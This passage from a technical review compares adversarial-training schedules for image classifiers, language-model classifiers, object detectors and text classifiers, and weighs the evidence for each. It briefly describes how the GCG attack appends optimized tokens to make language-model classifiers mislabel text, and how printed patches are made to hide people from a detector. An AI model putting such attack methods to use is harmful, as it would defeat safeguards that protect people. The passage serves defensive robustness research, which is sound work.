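| MNIST | 0.977 → 0.985 | 0.938 → 0.932 | 0.938 → 0.931 | 0.938 → 0.931 |

The schedule raised AUC under attack by more than 0.09 on both CIFAR datasets and lowered it slightly on MNIST. Sitawarin and colleagues found the opposite pattern for DAT in ordinary classification, where it helped on MNIST and reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. The benefit also depends on the loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, the schedule raised AUC under AutoAttack from 0.268 to 0.438 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.270 to 0.271 on CIFAR-100.

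AutoAttack is a less demanding test here than in ordinary classification. Its attacks are designed to change an image's label, which may not be the best way to disturb a ranking, and the Carlini–Wagner attack did more damage in every row of the table. The CIFAR figures are also close to or below 0.5, the AUC of a network that gives every image the same score, attacked or not. Part of the gain could therefore come from scores that respond less to any change in the image. However, the clean AUC rose slightly on all three datasets, which is evidence against the extreme version of this explanation.

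The published pseudocode reverses the stopping rule, as DAT's pseudocode does. If the code followed the reversed rule, almost every attack would stop after one step once the threshold reached zero, so the last part of training would use weak attacks. The paper's text describes the opposite, but the result differs so much from DAT's on CIFAR-10 that the code should be checked.

### Raising the number of attack steps on language models

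Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models as classifiers, such as spam detectors, on a schedule much like CAT's. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a text. In each iteration, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens and keeps the best one it tries. The attack succeeds if it makes the model mislabel a text that it had labelled correctly.

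In round r of R, the attack runs for

$$k = 8 + \frac{r}{R}(64 - 8)$$

iterations. A model with a billion parameters trained for eight rounds, so each round added seven iterations. In every round, the program attacks 200 more texts, adds them to a pool of all earlier attacks, and trains on 1,000 examples from this pool and the clean data. The pool does the same job as CAT's batch mixing, although it favours recent attacks and those with a high loss.

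Howe and colleagues used the schedule because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds, whereas Cai and colleagues worried about strong attacks coming too early. Howe and colleagues' finding is a reason not to stay at eight iterations, but it doesn't rule out using 64 from the start, which would mainly require more computation.

On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. The models also became more robust to attacks of 128 iterations, twice the maximum used in training, whereas CAT's networks without quantization collapsed under longer attacks. The protection didn't reliably extend to attacks that put the tokens at the start of the text.

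Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, so a schedule had little lost clean accuracy to recover. Because these experiments didn't include a run at constant strength, we also can't tell whether the schedule contributed to the robustness. They are weaker evidence for a schedule than the CIFAR-10 experiments, most of which at least include a constant-strength baseline.

Howe and colleagues also trained some models against a simpler attack that draws ten new random tokens on each attempt and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label. Stopping early saves computation, but it doesn't make the example friendlier as FAT's similar rule with τ = 0 does. Because each attempt uses new tokens, continuing after a success wouldn't push the text further past the decision boundary.

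### New patches for object detectors

Training in rounds doesn't always involve a strength schedule. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) created patches, small printed patterns that hide a person from a detector, against the detector YOLOv10. They trained the detector on these patches, created new ones against the hardened detector, and repeated this for five rounds. They optimized every patch for 150 epochs with the same settings, so only the target changed. They didn't stop early when the optimization converged or the detector missed the person. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses the term "adversarial curriculum" for examples from an attacker that trains alongside the model.

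The patch experiments are more relevant to CAT's problem of forgetting. When Bayer and colleagues trained each detector only on the three newest patches, it resisted the previous round's patches less well than the detector before it had. The problem disappeared when they kept all earlier patches in the training data, which is similar to batch mixing. They think this was probably because the old patches also made the training data more varied. Even with all earlier patches included, training only partly restored performance against the next round's patches.

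### Friendly examples in text

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, adapted friendly examples to sentences. Their method replaces words in a sentence until a classifier mislabels it, then restores the last word replaced. Unlike FAT's examples, the resulting sentence stays just short of misclassification.

Their first experiment seems to strongly support friendly examples. They trained a classifier to label movie-review sentences as positive or negative, using only altered sentences, and tested it on clean ones. Test accuracy was about 15% with the full attack and about 93% with the last word restored, the same as after training on the original sentences.

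But 15% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier must have learned something systematically wrong. The attack probably added words that the original classifier associated with the opposite label, and the new classifier learned to reverse their meaning. In adversarial training, fresh attacks on the current network would expose this mistake, but here the altered sentences came from attacks on the original classifier. Mixing fully attacked sentences with the original ones also removed almost all the harm. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, that mixture gave 92.2% clean accuracy, against 92.4% without any attacked sentences.

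Their full method, geometry-aware adversarial training, adds the friendly sentences to the original ones and runs a gradient attack on the embeddings of both. The baseline, FreeLB++, runs the same kind of attack on only the original sentences. With 30 attack steps, the method raised accuracy under the word-substitution attack TextFooler from 45.6% to 52.5% on short reviews and from 49.8% to 59.0% on long ones. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on the short reviews and rose by 0.1 points on the long ones.

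These robust gains are larger than those FAT achieved on CIFAR-10, but the method also trains on twice as many starting texts as the baseline, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the texts' position near the boundary. The tests used three word- and character-level attacks with limits on how much they could change, and text has no standard counterpart to AutoAttack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives harder adversarial examples more weight.
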